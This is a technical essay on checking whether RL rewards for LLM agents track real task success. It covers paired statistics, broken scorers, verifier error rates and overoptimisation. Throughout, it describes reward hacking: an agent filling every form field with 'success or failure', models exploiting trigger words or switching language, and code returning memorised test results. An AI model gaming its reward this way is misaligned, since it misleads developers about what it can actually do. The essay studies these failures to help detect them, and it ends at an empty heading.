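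SOP-Bench has 150 aircraft inspection tasks, and AWS recommends dividing the data into training, validation and test sets. If its team used the public tasks and followed this advice, the test set had fewer than 150 tasks, and a 20% split would have 30. On 30 tasks, a gain of 13 points means completing about four more tasks. If the 13% gain was relative to a baseline of 50%, it was only 6.5 points, which is within the margin of error even with all 150 tasks.

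These margins are wider than necessary if both agents attempt the same tasks. Most of the luck in a small test set comes from whether its tasks happen to be easy, and this affects both agents alike. A paired comparison removes much of it by looking only at the tasks on which the result changed. If the trained agent gains g tasks that the untrained one failed, and loses l tasks that the untrained one got right, the difference is (g − l)/n and its standard error is

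√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

Suppose the trained agent gains 30 tasks out of 150 and loses 10. The difference is 13.3 points with a 95% margin of 8 points, so the true gain is probably between 5 and 21 points. If it gains 70 and loses 50, the difference is still 13.3 points, but the margin is 14, so the result is compatible with no improvement. On a test of 30 tasks, gaining six and losing two also gives 13.3 points, with a margin of about 18. AWS could therefore have made its result much more informative by also publishing the number of tasks gained and the number lost.

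Schabert and Peters treat uncertainty more carefully than AWS does. They estimated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from their own results to see how much the estimate varies. With about 1,880 attempts in each condition, the smallest model's success rate rose by 2.3 points when it received the procedure step by step, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +5.4. They don't count this as a significant gain. They treat their results for single procedures, which had between 30 and 274 tasks each, as descriptive only, and AWS's result for aircraft inspection would also be descriptive by that standard. Their interval is about as wide as the formula for independent samples predicts. A paired analysis might have narrowed it, because both conditions used the same tasks.

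Running each task several times also reduces uncertainty, but only the part that comes from variation between attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at each of 150 tasks, moving from one attempt per task to eight reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 1.4 percentage points. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, more attempts add no information, and the remaining uncertainty is about whether these tasks are typical.

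A small test can be enough when the effect is very large. NVIDIA reports in a tutorial that 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its Nemotron 3 Nano model's score on 32 held-out maths problems from seven correct answers (21.9%) to 29 (90.6%). That gain is far larger than the margin of error of about 18 points. However, the prompts told the model to put its answer inside a particular kind of box, so some of the 22 additional successes may have come from following that instruction. A larger test set would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't show how much of the gain came from answers becoming easier for the grader to read.

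None of these margins includes the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning uses random samples of the agent's own behaviour, so two runs with the same reward and data can produce agents of different quality. AWS reports one successful agent, which is not enough to estimate this variation. If the true success rates of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 4 points, combining this with the paired sampling error in the example above would widen the margin from 8 points to about 11.

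A company deciding whether to deploy this particular agent needs to know only how well it performs, so variation between training runs doesn't matter. But AWS draws a conclusion about its reward function, and testing that conclusion takes several runs, because a good reward should produce improvement in most of them. Runs can be cheap for small models (NVIDIA's cost less than $5), though training an agent with many turns and tool calls would cost more.

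Developers can also create an apparent gain by testing several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and reporting the best score. Suppose that five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and independent measurement errors. On a test of 150 tasks, the best of the five will score about 5 points too high on average. On 30 tasks it will score about 11 points too high, which is most of the gain that AWS reports, if that gain was in points. Real checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the bias would be smaller. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint on the validation set and then measuring that checkpoint once on the test set.

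AWS recommends keeping a separate test set, but it also tells developers to evaluate on that set, read the rollouts where the reward and the evaluation disagree, adjust the reward or the data, and train again. After several rounds, the developers have chosen a reward partly because it did well on those test tasks. Schabert and Peters acknowledge a similar weakness, since they corrected their written procedures using some of the tasks on which they later reported results. AWS doesn't say how many designs its team tried before the one that worked. Testing on new tasks, held back until the end, would show how much of the gain remains on tasks that didn't influence the design.

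### The coding agent that learned to ask questions

In the aircraft case, both measures rose, but it is hard to tell why. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* describes a project in which the agent learned one part of its task but barely improved on the most important part.

The team trained Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 model on 500 programming tasks. Each began with a vague request from a simulated user, who had the full specification but revealed a detail only when the agent asked for it. On each turn the agent could ask a question or submit code. Submitting code ended the rollout, and the scorer ran the code against hidden tests. The team intended that an agent would have to ask questions to write correct code.

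The reward had four components. The agent received up to 1.0 for correctness, in proportion to the number of tests its code passed. It received 0.6 for asking a question on its first turn and later submitting code, or 0.36 if it asked on a later turn. It lost 0.4 for submitting code on the first turn and 0.1 for repeating nearly the same message twice at the end.

During training, the share of rollouts with clarifying questions rose from roughly 34% to 96%, but the correctness of the code barely changed. The team found that the correctness scorer had returned the same value for every rollout, because the program meant to run the agent's code never ran it. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so correctness, the reward component with the largest weight, had no influence on training.

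The table shows what this did to the reward, assuming that the scorer always returned 0 and leaving out the penalty for repetition.

| Rollout | Intended reward | Reward with the broken scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first, code passes every test | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks first, code fails every test | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Submits at once, code passes every test | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Submits at once, code fails every test | −0.4 | −0.4 |

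With the broken scorer, the agent received one point more for asking a question than for guessing, and the quality of its code did not affect its reward, so it learned to ask questions and disregard code quality. Even with a working scorer, asking a question and then submitting useless code would have earned the same reward as solving the problem at once.

The agent was rewarded directly for asking questions, just as it was for per-field accuracy in the aircraft case, so the rise in questions shows that the training algorithm worked but not that the questions were useful. The reward component for asking also stopped teaching the agent much once nearly every rollout contained a question. If the agent asks first in 96% of rollouts and each group has eight rollouts, about 72% of groups will have a question in all eight, and this component will give all eight the same reward.

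AWS doesn't explain how it knows that correctness barely moved. If this figure came from the broken scorer, the code might have improved or got worse without the figure showing it. The word "barely" suggests that AWS measured correctness separately, because the broken scorer's value wouldn't have moved at all.

The broken scorer may also explain an earlier failure. In a previous version of the reward, the agent earned the bonus for asking questions only if its code was correct, and it got extra credit for short conversations. It learned to submit code on the first turn every time. AWS attributes this to the difficulty of the programming tasks, which meant that the agent almost never earned the bonus, while guessing kept the conversation short. AWS doesn't say when the scorer broke, but if it was already broken at that point, the agent could never have earned the bonus, even with correct code.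 The team's decision to reward questions separately from correctness would then have been a response to a bug, and the original design might have worked with a repaired scorer.

To find dead components, AWS recommends recording how much each component varies within groups of rollouts, since the total reward can look normal as long as the other components vary. A lack of variation, which AWS calls unambiguous, shows that a component isn't contributing to training, but not why. Correctness would also be 0 for every rollout if the scorer worked but the tasks were too hard for the agent. A developer can tell a broken scorer from overly hard tasks by scoring a program known to be correct. A working scorer will give it full marks, whereas the one in this project would have given it the same score as everything else.

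## Scoring the same outputs with the reward and the evaluation

A developer can measure how often a reward errs on the agent's own work by scoring the same rollouts with both the reward and the external evaluation and comparing the results. This takes the fewest resources of any check on a reward because it doesn't require a training run. Running a scorer on one correct program can show that the scorer is broken, but not how often it errs.

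The developer runs the untrained agent several times on each task in a sample and saves the full text of every rollout. The reward function and the strict scorer both score this text, each using its own parser. If the strict scorer instead received output already extracted by the reward's parser, the comparison would miss faults like Amazon's lenient parser. When the reward is dense and the evaluation is exact match, only a rollout with full reward should count as a pass.

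### Agreement and the two kinds of error

Suppose 200 rollouts give these results:

| | Passes the evaluation | Fails the evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the reward | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Fails the reward | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The two scores agree on 160 of the 200 rollouts, or 80%. The reward passes 50% of the rollouts and the evaluation passes 40%, so two unrelated scores with these pass rates would agree on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

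Chance agreement is highest when nearly all cases get the same label. This affects the agreement of over 90% that *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* reports between people and judging models. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and three-way agreement between them and the judge was 94.7% both on whether a simulated tool had made something up and on whether the simulated user had. But the judge found such fabrications in only about 1% of test conversations, so a judge that never reported any might have agreed with the experts just as often. Three-way agreement was 82.7% on whether the agent had reached the user's goal, which is the verdict a developer would use as a reward.

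Kappa does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, so a developer also needs to know the rate of each. In the table, the reward accepts 30 of the 120 failures, a false-positive rate of 25%, and rejects 10 of the 80 successes, a false-negative rate of 12.5%.

If the rollouts were independent, the 95% margin on the false-positive rate would be about 8 points either way. But errors on the same task tend to occur together. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the 200 rollouts came from 25 tasks with eight attempts each, that correlation would widen the margin to 13 points or more. More tasks with fewer attempts at each would give a better estimate.

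A reward's overall accuracy can hide a high false-positive rate. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, compared two rewards for an agent that searches for information and runs code. A language model judges whether the agent's final answer is correct for the answer reward, and whether its tool calls were complete for the tool-use reward. People labelled 925 of the agent's trajectories (rollouts) for correctness. The answer reward matched their labels 65.3% of the time and the tool-use reward 74.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the tool-use reward is more reliable.

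The reported F1 scores are 76.2% for the answer reward and 84.6% for the tool-use reward. F1 is 2a / (2a + e), where a is the number of successes that the reward accepts and e is its total number of errors. Combined with the accuracies, these scores imply that the answer reward correctly rejected 91 trajectories and the tool-use reward only about 42. If both rewards were scored against the same labels, accepting every trajectory would have given an accuracy of at least 70%, and possibly as much as 90%. The tool-use reward's 74.6% may therefore be no better than accepting everything, and on the same assumption it accepted more than half of the failures.

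The comparison also used a larger judge (Qwen3-235B) than the one used to compute rewards in training (Qwen3-30B), so the error rates of the training reward could be quite different.

### What each error does to training

A wrongly accepted output gets a positive advantage whenever another attempt at the same task scores lower, so training makes that output more likely. A wrongly rejected output gets a negative advantage if another attempt passes. If the reward rejects every attempt in the group, including the only correct one, the agent learns nothing from the correct attempt.

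The effect is easiest to calculate if the errors are random. With the rates in the table, a success earns an average reward of 0.875 and a failure 0.25. The difference, 0.625, is called Youden's index, or J. It equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so a perfect reward has a J of 1. In the mathematical model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate if J is negative. When J is positive, errors in the reward mainly slow learning.

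Reward errors can also lower the final result, as Gupta and Joshi found in experiments with a fixed training budget or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. False positives seem to lower it more than false negatives do. In the code-generation experiments from *Rate or Fate?* at J = 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

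A developer who knows both error rates can correct for random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such corrections into GRPO-style training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. In the example, replacing each reward r with (r − 0.25) / 0.625 makes an accepted output count as 1.2 and a rejected one as −0.4, so successes average 1 and failures average 0. The correction has to come after GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, because standardizing would cancel it.

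This correction assumes that the agent can't influence which of its failures pass, but it often can, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the reward wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the reward was correct. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The 30 wrongly accepted rollouts in the table are therefore more worrying if they share a feature, and a developer has to read them to find out.

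Agents can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, Egashira and colleagues' model learned to answer in Chinese. This restores the reward, but the answers may be no use to people who wanted them in English.

The likely errors depend on how the reward checks an answer. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in a different form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewrites. Code tests mostly accept too much, because a few tests can't cover every way a program may be wrong.

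Language-model judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On the MATH-500 maths problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. J, which is one minus the two error rates, is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge, so either would work if the errors were random. But some judges accept an answer just because it opens with a phrase that suggests reasoning. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

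These results come mostly from maths and single programs. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the scripts that grade tool-using agents, with exploit rates of up to 22.3%. They found no studies of how those errors affect training.

### Ranking attempts at the same task

Agreement, kappa and error rates pool rollouts from different tasks, but GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so a reward can look good on pooled measures just by giving easy tasks higher scores. For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. It succeeds on eight attempts at each of the ten easy tasks and on two attempts at each of the ten hard ones. The table shows three possible rewards.

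| Reward | Easy task: success / failure | Hard task: success / failure | Pooled correlation with success | Within-task ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 | −0.40 | 1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as passes, reward A agrees with the evaluation on 160 of the 200 rollouts and has a kappa of 0.6, the same as in the earlier table. But the agent learns nothing from it because all ten attempts at a task get the same score.

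Reward B scores failures slightly higher than successes at the same task. On an easy task with eight successes and two failures, GRPO therefore gives each failure an advantage of +2 and each success −0.5. Training on Reward B would make the agent fail more often, even though the pooled correlation is 0.50. Reward C gives hard tasks higher scores, so its correlation is negative. It would still train the agent well, because it always scores a success above a failure at the same task.

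The within-task ranking in the last column is the better measure for group-based training. For each task with at least one success and one failure, the developer pairs every successful attempt with every failed one and calculates the share of pairs in which the success has the higher reward, counting ties as half. The measure is the average of these shares over tasks, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It leaves out tasks on which the agent always fails, although a dense reward may still vary between those attempts and affect training. On those tasks, a developer can compare the reward with per-field accuracy from the strict scorer.

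*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both pooled and within-task results for τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. The pooled results use one attempt per task and measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The within-task results use each score to pick the best of eight attempts at each task, so they depend on how the score ranks attempts at the same task.

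On the 50 airline tasks, a score based on the steps in which the Gemma4-4B model was least confident had an AUROC of 0.834. Yet the attempts it picked succeeded only 28.0% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the average attempt. The high AUROC did not predict this poor result, although the shortfall is about three tasks and the two tests used different rollouts, so it could be chance.

Oh and colleagues propose a score that compares how likely the agent's actions are under the trained model and under an earlier version of it. The score did well both at predicting success, with an AUROC of 0.865, and at choosing between attempts, where 48.0% of its picks succeeded. The comparison with other scores favours their score somewhat, because they chose the best way of combining its values for each test. They did not use any of these scores as training rewards.

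Testing whether a score picks the best attempt is also incomplete, because it ignores how the score ranks the rest. *SWE-RM* (2025), which develops a reward model for software-engineering agents, concludes that reinforcement learning also needs a score that separates good attempts from bad ones across the whole ranking and is well calibrated, so that, for instance, about 70% of the attempts scored 0.7 succeed.

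### Whether agreement predicts the result of training

Most of the evidence on this question comes from reward models that predict human preferences. Researchers usually test these models for accuracy, the share of text pairs in which the model scores the better text higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained language models against reward models of varying accuracy in a synthetic setting. They found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained against it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently.

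*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a reward model's accuracy was a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several answers. It describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning, which also depend on the training setup. It advises developers to adapt the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model to their own setup instead of using the finished model as is.

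A reward model's accuracy may predict training results poorly because researchers measure it on the wrong outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward only to the training tasks and to outputs from the model being trained, which may differ greatly from the texts in a benchmark. Scoring the agent's own rollouts with both the reward and the evaluation avoids this problem, at least at the start.

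Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences in reward. A reward of 0.501 for every success and 0.500 for every failure has perfect accuracy but almost no variance. An algorithm that uses the raw differences would learn very slowly from it, especially with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO would scale up these differences, but it would also magnify any noise of the same size.

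Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim that their more recent benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, predicts training results better than older ones. It tests whether reward models recognize answers that suit a particular user. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model against each of six reward models and compared the ranking of the trained models with the reward models' ranking on the benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.37, and 0.26 when the reward models only picked the best of 16 answers. They call the relationship strong, and it was stronger than for the two older benchmarks they tested. But with only six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They defend the result by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject area, but this doesn't make up for having only six models.

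For language-model judges, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Large differences in accuracy may therefore predict whether training helps or harms, but smaller differences are less reliable predictors. They also describe a checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

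Li and colleagues' results fit the prediction, since the tool-use reward had the higher accuracy and also led to the better agent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the tool-use reward matched the reference answer on 51.6% of a set of factual questions, compared with 45.2% when trained on the answer reward. However, the tool-use runs trained only the part of the agent that calls tools, which was already ahead by 3 points before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't account for the whole difference.

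*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested double scoring more directly. MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Before training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and ran both sets of tests on them. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the extended tests among those that passed the original ones. Zhang then trained the model once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extended tests for comparison.

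Leakiness predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks with a measurable leak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. But leakiness was a poor guide to how much training on the original tests would hurt performance. Training on the original tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher than training on the extended ones, while success on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit on that drop was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

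The model could have learned from bad rewards, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests. Yet the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and a search found no sign of deliberate tricks. I think these errors were too specific to individual tasks for the model to learn a general exploit. Zhang doesn't claim that the result holds for larger models or longer runs. The extended tests also had errors, and Zhang could confirm mistakes in only 48% of the programs counted as wrongly accepted.

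### The same reward after training

If the agent finds a general exploit, the error rates measured before training no longer apply. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the reward from the 200-rollout example, then collects 200 new rollouts on the same tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 70 | 60 |
| Pass only the reward | 30 | 130 |
| Pass only the evaluation | 10 | 0 |
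| Fail both | 90 | 10 |
| Success according to the reward | 50% | 95% |
| Success according to the evaluation | 40% | 30% |
| Agreement | 80% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Share of failures that the reward accepts | 25% | 93% |

The reward function is the same in both columns, but its false-positive rate rose from 25% to 93% because the agent now fails in a different way. For example, if the reward accepts any field that contains the correct value, an agent can always pass by writing "success or failure" in every field. Before training, it might do this occasionally when unsure, and most of its other failures would be ordinary mistakes that the reward rejects. Training makes the trick more common because it works on every form and is easier than carrying out the inspection. J was 0.625 at the start, so the agent would have improved if the reward's errors had been random.

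Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which the reward for medical answers came from a weak judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. In the example, the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong rises from 30% to 68%. Gupta and Joshi caution that there is little direct evidence on how the error rates of checkers that use a reference answer change during training.

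Double scoring before training can also miss an exploit. If the untrained agent uses an exploit in one of every 200 rollouts, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of missing it. In a training run with 1,024 rollouts per step, the exploit would appear about five times per step, and each time it could earn a positive advantage.

To find rare exploits, developers can write bad outputs themselves and run both scorers on them. For the aircraft form, they could try an empty form, a correct form in the wrong tag, and a form that lists every possible value in each field. But they will test only the tricks they think of, and training can reinforce any trick the agent happens to produce. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training.

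## Tracking reward and evaluation through a training run

Scoring a model on both the reward and the evaluation at the start and end of training can show that the two have diverged, but not when or how. To find out, a developer can save a checkpoint every few steps and score each one on both measures.

It is safer to run every checkpoint, including the untrained model, on one fixed set of training tasks and one fixed set of held-out tasks with the same settings, and then score the saved rollouts with both the reward function and the strict scorer, than to rely on the reward curve that the training software records. Each point on that curve covers only that step's batch of tasks, so the curve moves whenever a batch happens to be easy. With the default settings in AWS's *Hyperparameters reference*, some rollouts may also come from a version of the model up to three steps old. AWS recommends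 sampling at temperature 1 in training, to keep the rollouts varied, and at temperature 0 in evaluation, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. A gap between the training and evaluation curves could therefore come from the sampling settings alone.

### Five patterns

| Training reward | TSR | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Better work on the task; more readable answers; a shortcut that the benchmark also accepts | Success rate among readable answers; the score when the agent gets no useful information from its tools |
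| Rises | Flat | Overfitting to the training tasks; a lenient reward; better forms that still contain an error; too few test tasks | The three-part gap described below; the margin of error |
| Rises | Falls | An exploit; a format that the benchmark can't read; a per-field reward that favours a rarely correct combination of values | Completion rate; per-field accuracy under the strict scorer; the rollouts that only the reward accepts |
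| Flat | Rises | Harder training batches; reward components that cancel out; the same number of wrong fields on fewer forms | The same training tasks at every checkpoint; each component separately; the number of errors per form |
| Flat | Flat | Equal rewards within groups; a broken scorer; too little training; an agent already near its limit | The share of groups with equal rewards; the score of a known correct answer; a longer run; a stronger model's score |

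When the reward rises and the TSR falls, the most useful extra measurement is per-field accuracy under the strict scorer. If accuracy also rises, the agent is filling in more fields correctly but completing fewer forms correctly, which a per-field reward can encourage without any exploit. If it falls, the reward is giving credit for output that the strict scorer rejects or can't parse, and the completion rate shows whether the format is the cause.

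The TSR can rise while the reward stays flat. This can happen at constant per-field accuracy if the wrong fields become concentrated on fewer forms. But a per-field reward doesn't favour that change, so a developer should first check whether the training batches got harder or a growing penalty hid an improvement in correctness.

When both are flat, the agent may be getting equal rewards in most groups. AWS recommends reducing the group size from eight to four and using more tasks per batch, and says this should reduce the number of groups with equal rewards, but it would probably increase it. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and the reward is binary, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure, compared with 19% for a group of four. With 128 tasks per step, about 43 groups of eight would be useful for training, compared with 24 groups of four. Doubling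 the batch to 256 tasks would raise the number of useful groups of four to about 47, but about 209 groups would have equal rewards, compared with 85 for 128 groups of eight. AWS also lists 128 as the largest batch its service accepts.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

A gap between the training reward and the TSR can have several causes at once. For a per-field reward on a scale from 0 to 1, a developer can separate three of them with two intermediate measurements, the held-out reward and the per-field accuracy that the strict scorer gives to the same held-out rollouts:

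training reward − TSR = (training reward − held-out reward) + (held-out reward − per-field accuracy) + (per-field accuracy − TSR)

The three differences measure generalisation, leniency and partial credit. Suppose the four values after training are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. The total gap is 0.35, of which 0.05 comes from generalisation, 0.15 from leniency and 0.15 from partial credit.

- **Generalisation (0.05).** The agent earns slightly less on new tasks under the same rule. More varied training tasks or a shorter run might reduce this.
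- **Leniency (0.15).** The reward gives credit that the strict scorer refuses on identical outputs. Running the strict matching rules on the text that the reward's parser extracts would show whether the cause is the parser or the matching.
- **Partial credit (0.15).** This is the share of all fields that are right but on a failed form. Since 45% of forms fail, a third of the fields on the average failed form are right (0.15 / 0.45), or two out of six.

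A gap at one checkpoint doesn't show what training changed, because part of the gap may have been there before training. The table adds invented values for the untrained model.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Held-out reward | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| Per-field accuracy, strict scorer | 0.48 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| TSR | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
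| Generalisation | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Leniency | 0.02 | 0.15 | +0.13 |
| Partial credit | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

The agent in this example got much better at the task and also learned to exploit a lenient rule. Partial credit accounts for as much of the final gap as leniency does, but its contribution shrank during training, so switching to a binary reward would address the wrong problem. The developer should fix the parser or the matching rule and train again.

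If the reward includes a bonus for asking questions or a penalty for unreadable answers, the developer has to remove these first, or they will affect the leniency figure. A reward with a maximum of 5.0 also has to be rescaled. Leniency can be negative if the reward rejects correct answers that the strict scorer accepts, and these wrongly rejected answers may cancel out wrongly accepted ones. If both scorers use the same answer key, a mistake in the key will not show up in the gap between their scores.

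### Flat held-out reward is not proof of hacking

AWS's guide says that if the training reward climbs while the held-out reward stays flat, the agent is hacking the reward and the developer should tighten the reward's parser. But AWS also warns that the held-out reward uses the same reward function as training, so it would not reveal a lenient parser. The warning is right, and it undermines the diagnosis, because the held-out reward can keep rising throughout a hacked run. In the example above, leniency inflates both the training reward of 0.90 and the held-out reward of 0.85.

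A flat held-out reward suggests instead that the agent has learned something specific to the training tasks. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, a documentation page for the same platform, interprets it this way and tells developers to compare training and held-out rewards to detect overfitting.

This can happen even when the reward is correct. In one experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, models trained on only eight maths problems, with a reward that compared each answer with the right one. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. At those steps, their accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 10.8 and 29.7 points respectively. The Llama model gained nothing afterwards. (The paper gives its best further gain as −1.9 points, although its definition of this figure doesn't allow negative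 values.) The Llama model needed at least 512 training problems to improve substantially on the benchmarks.

Memorising eight answers is hacking in the broad sense, because it earns reward without improvement at the task. Adding more training problems helped, but tightening the parser wouldn't have. A flat held-out reward doesn't rule out hacking, because some exploits, such as code that returns memorised test results, work only on the training tasks. In Amazon's stalled run, the held-out reward fell because of a faulty example in the prompt.

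The strict scorer helps distinguish overfitting from a lenient reward. If the held-out reward and strict scores are both flat, the developer should look for overfitting. If the held-out reward rises but strict per-field accuracy on the same rollouts doesn't, the reward is too lenient.

### Why early agreement can end

Early in training, an agent can often raise its reward in ways that also help with the task, such as finishing its forms or calling a tool it used to forget. Once it has made these improvements, more of the remaining reward may come from features that don't help with the task. Reward and task success then stop rising together, although the reward function hasn't changed.

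Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a proxy reward in a synthetic setting. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges as the "gold" standard. It scored the texts in 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring text in each. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score well on a proxy, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

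They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same outputs. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and the starting model's score is 0. According to this formula, the score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and is back at 0 when log d = α/β. The second distance is e, or about 2.7, times the first. Since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, a run whose gold score peaks at step 100 would be no better than the untrained model by about step 270. The formula is only a fit, however, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails very close to the starting point.

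Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for positive noise. On average, the gold score still keeps rising with the proxy score, by half a point for each extra point if the gold score and the noise have equal variance. A TSR that rises more slowly than the reward may therefore reflect noise. A clear fall requires a different kind of error, such as a flaw shared by outputs with very high rewards.

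Larger proxy reward models and more data led to better gold scores. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence to prevent over-optimisation, but it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. If the result holds elsewhere, a developer with a trustworthy evaluation could do as well without the penalty by choosing a checkpoint near the peak evaluation score.

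Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in gold reward is

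σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. More data does, but slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by only 11%. In their experiments, gains followed this square-root-of-logarithm pattern closely.

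These experiments all evaluated single responses, not agents that act over several turns. They also used learned proxy rewards. A reward for filling in forms is usually a written rule with one or two definite faults, so there is no reason to expect the same smooth curve.

A recent run on legal questions comes closer to a task with right answers, though it doesn't involve tools. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% (42 correct answers to 28). If the two results are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the fall is only just outside it. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. On the contract questions, the task with the best results, only 45% of outputs had the required format and 35% were correct.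 Assuming unreadable outputs were counted as wrong, 78% of the readable answers were correct. Accuracy alone would not have shown that completion had fallen far more than the quality of completed answers.

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount still ranks outputs perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. It also summarises Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that selecting among a model's outputs can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. A developer who stops training at the first drop in TSR may therefore stop too early, and a run with no drop by step 50 could still have one by step 500.

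### What theory proves about hackable rewards

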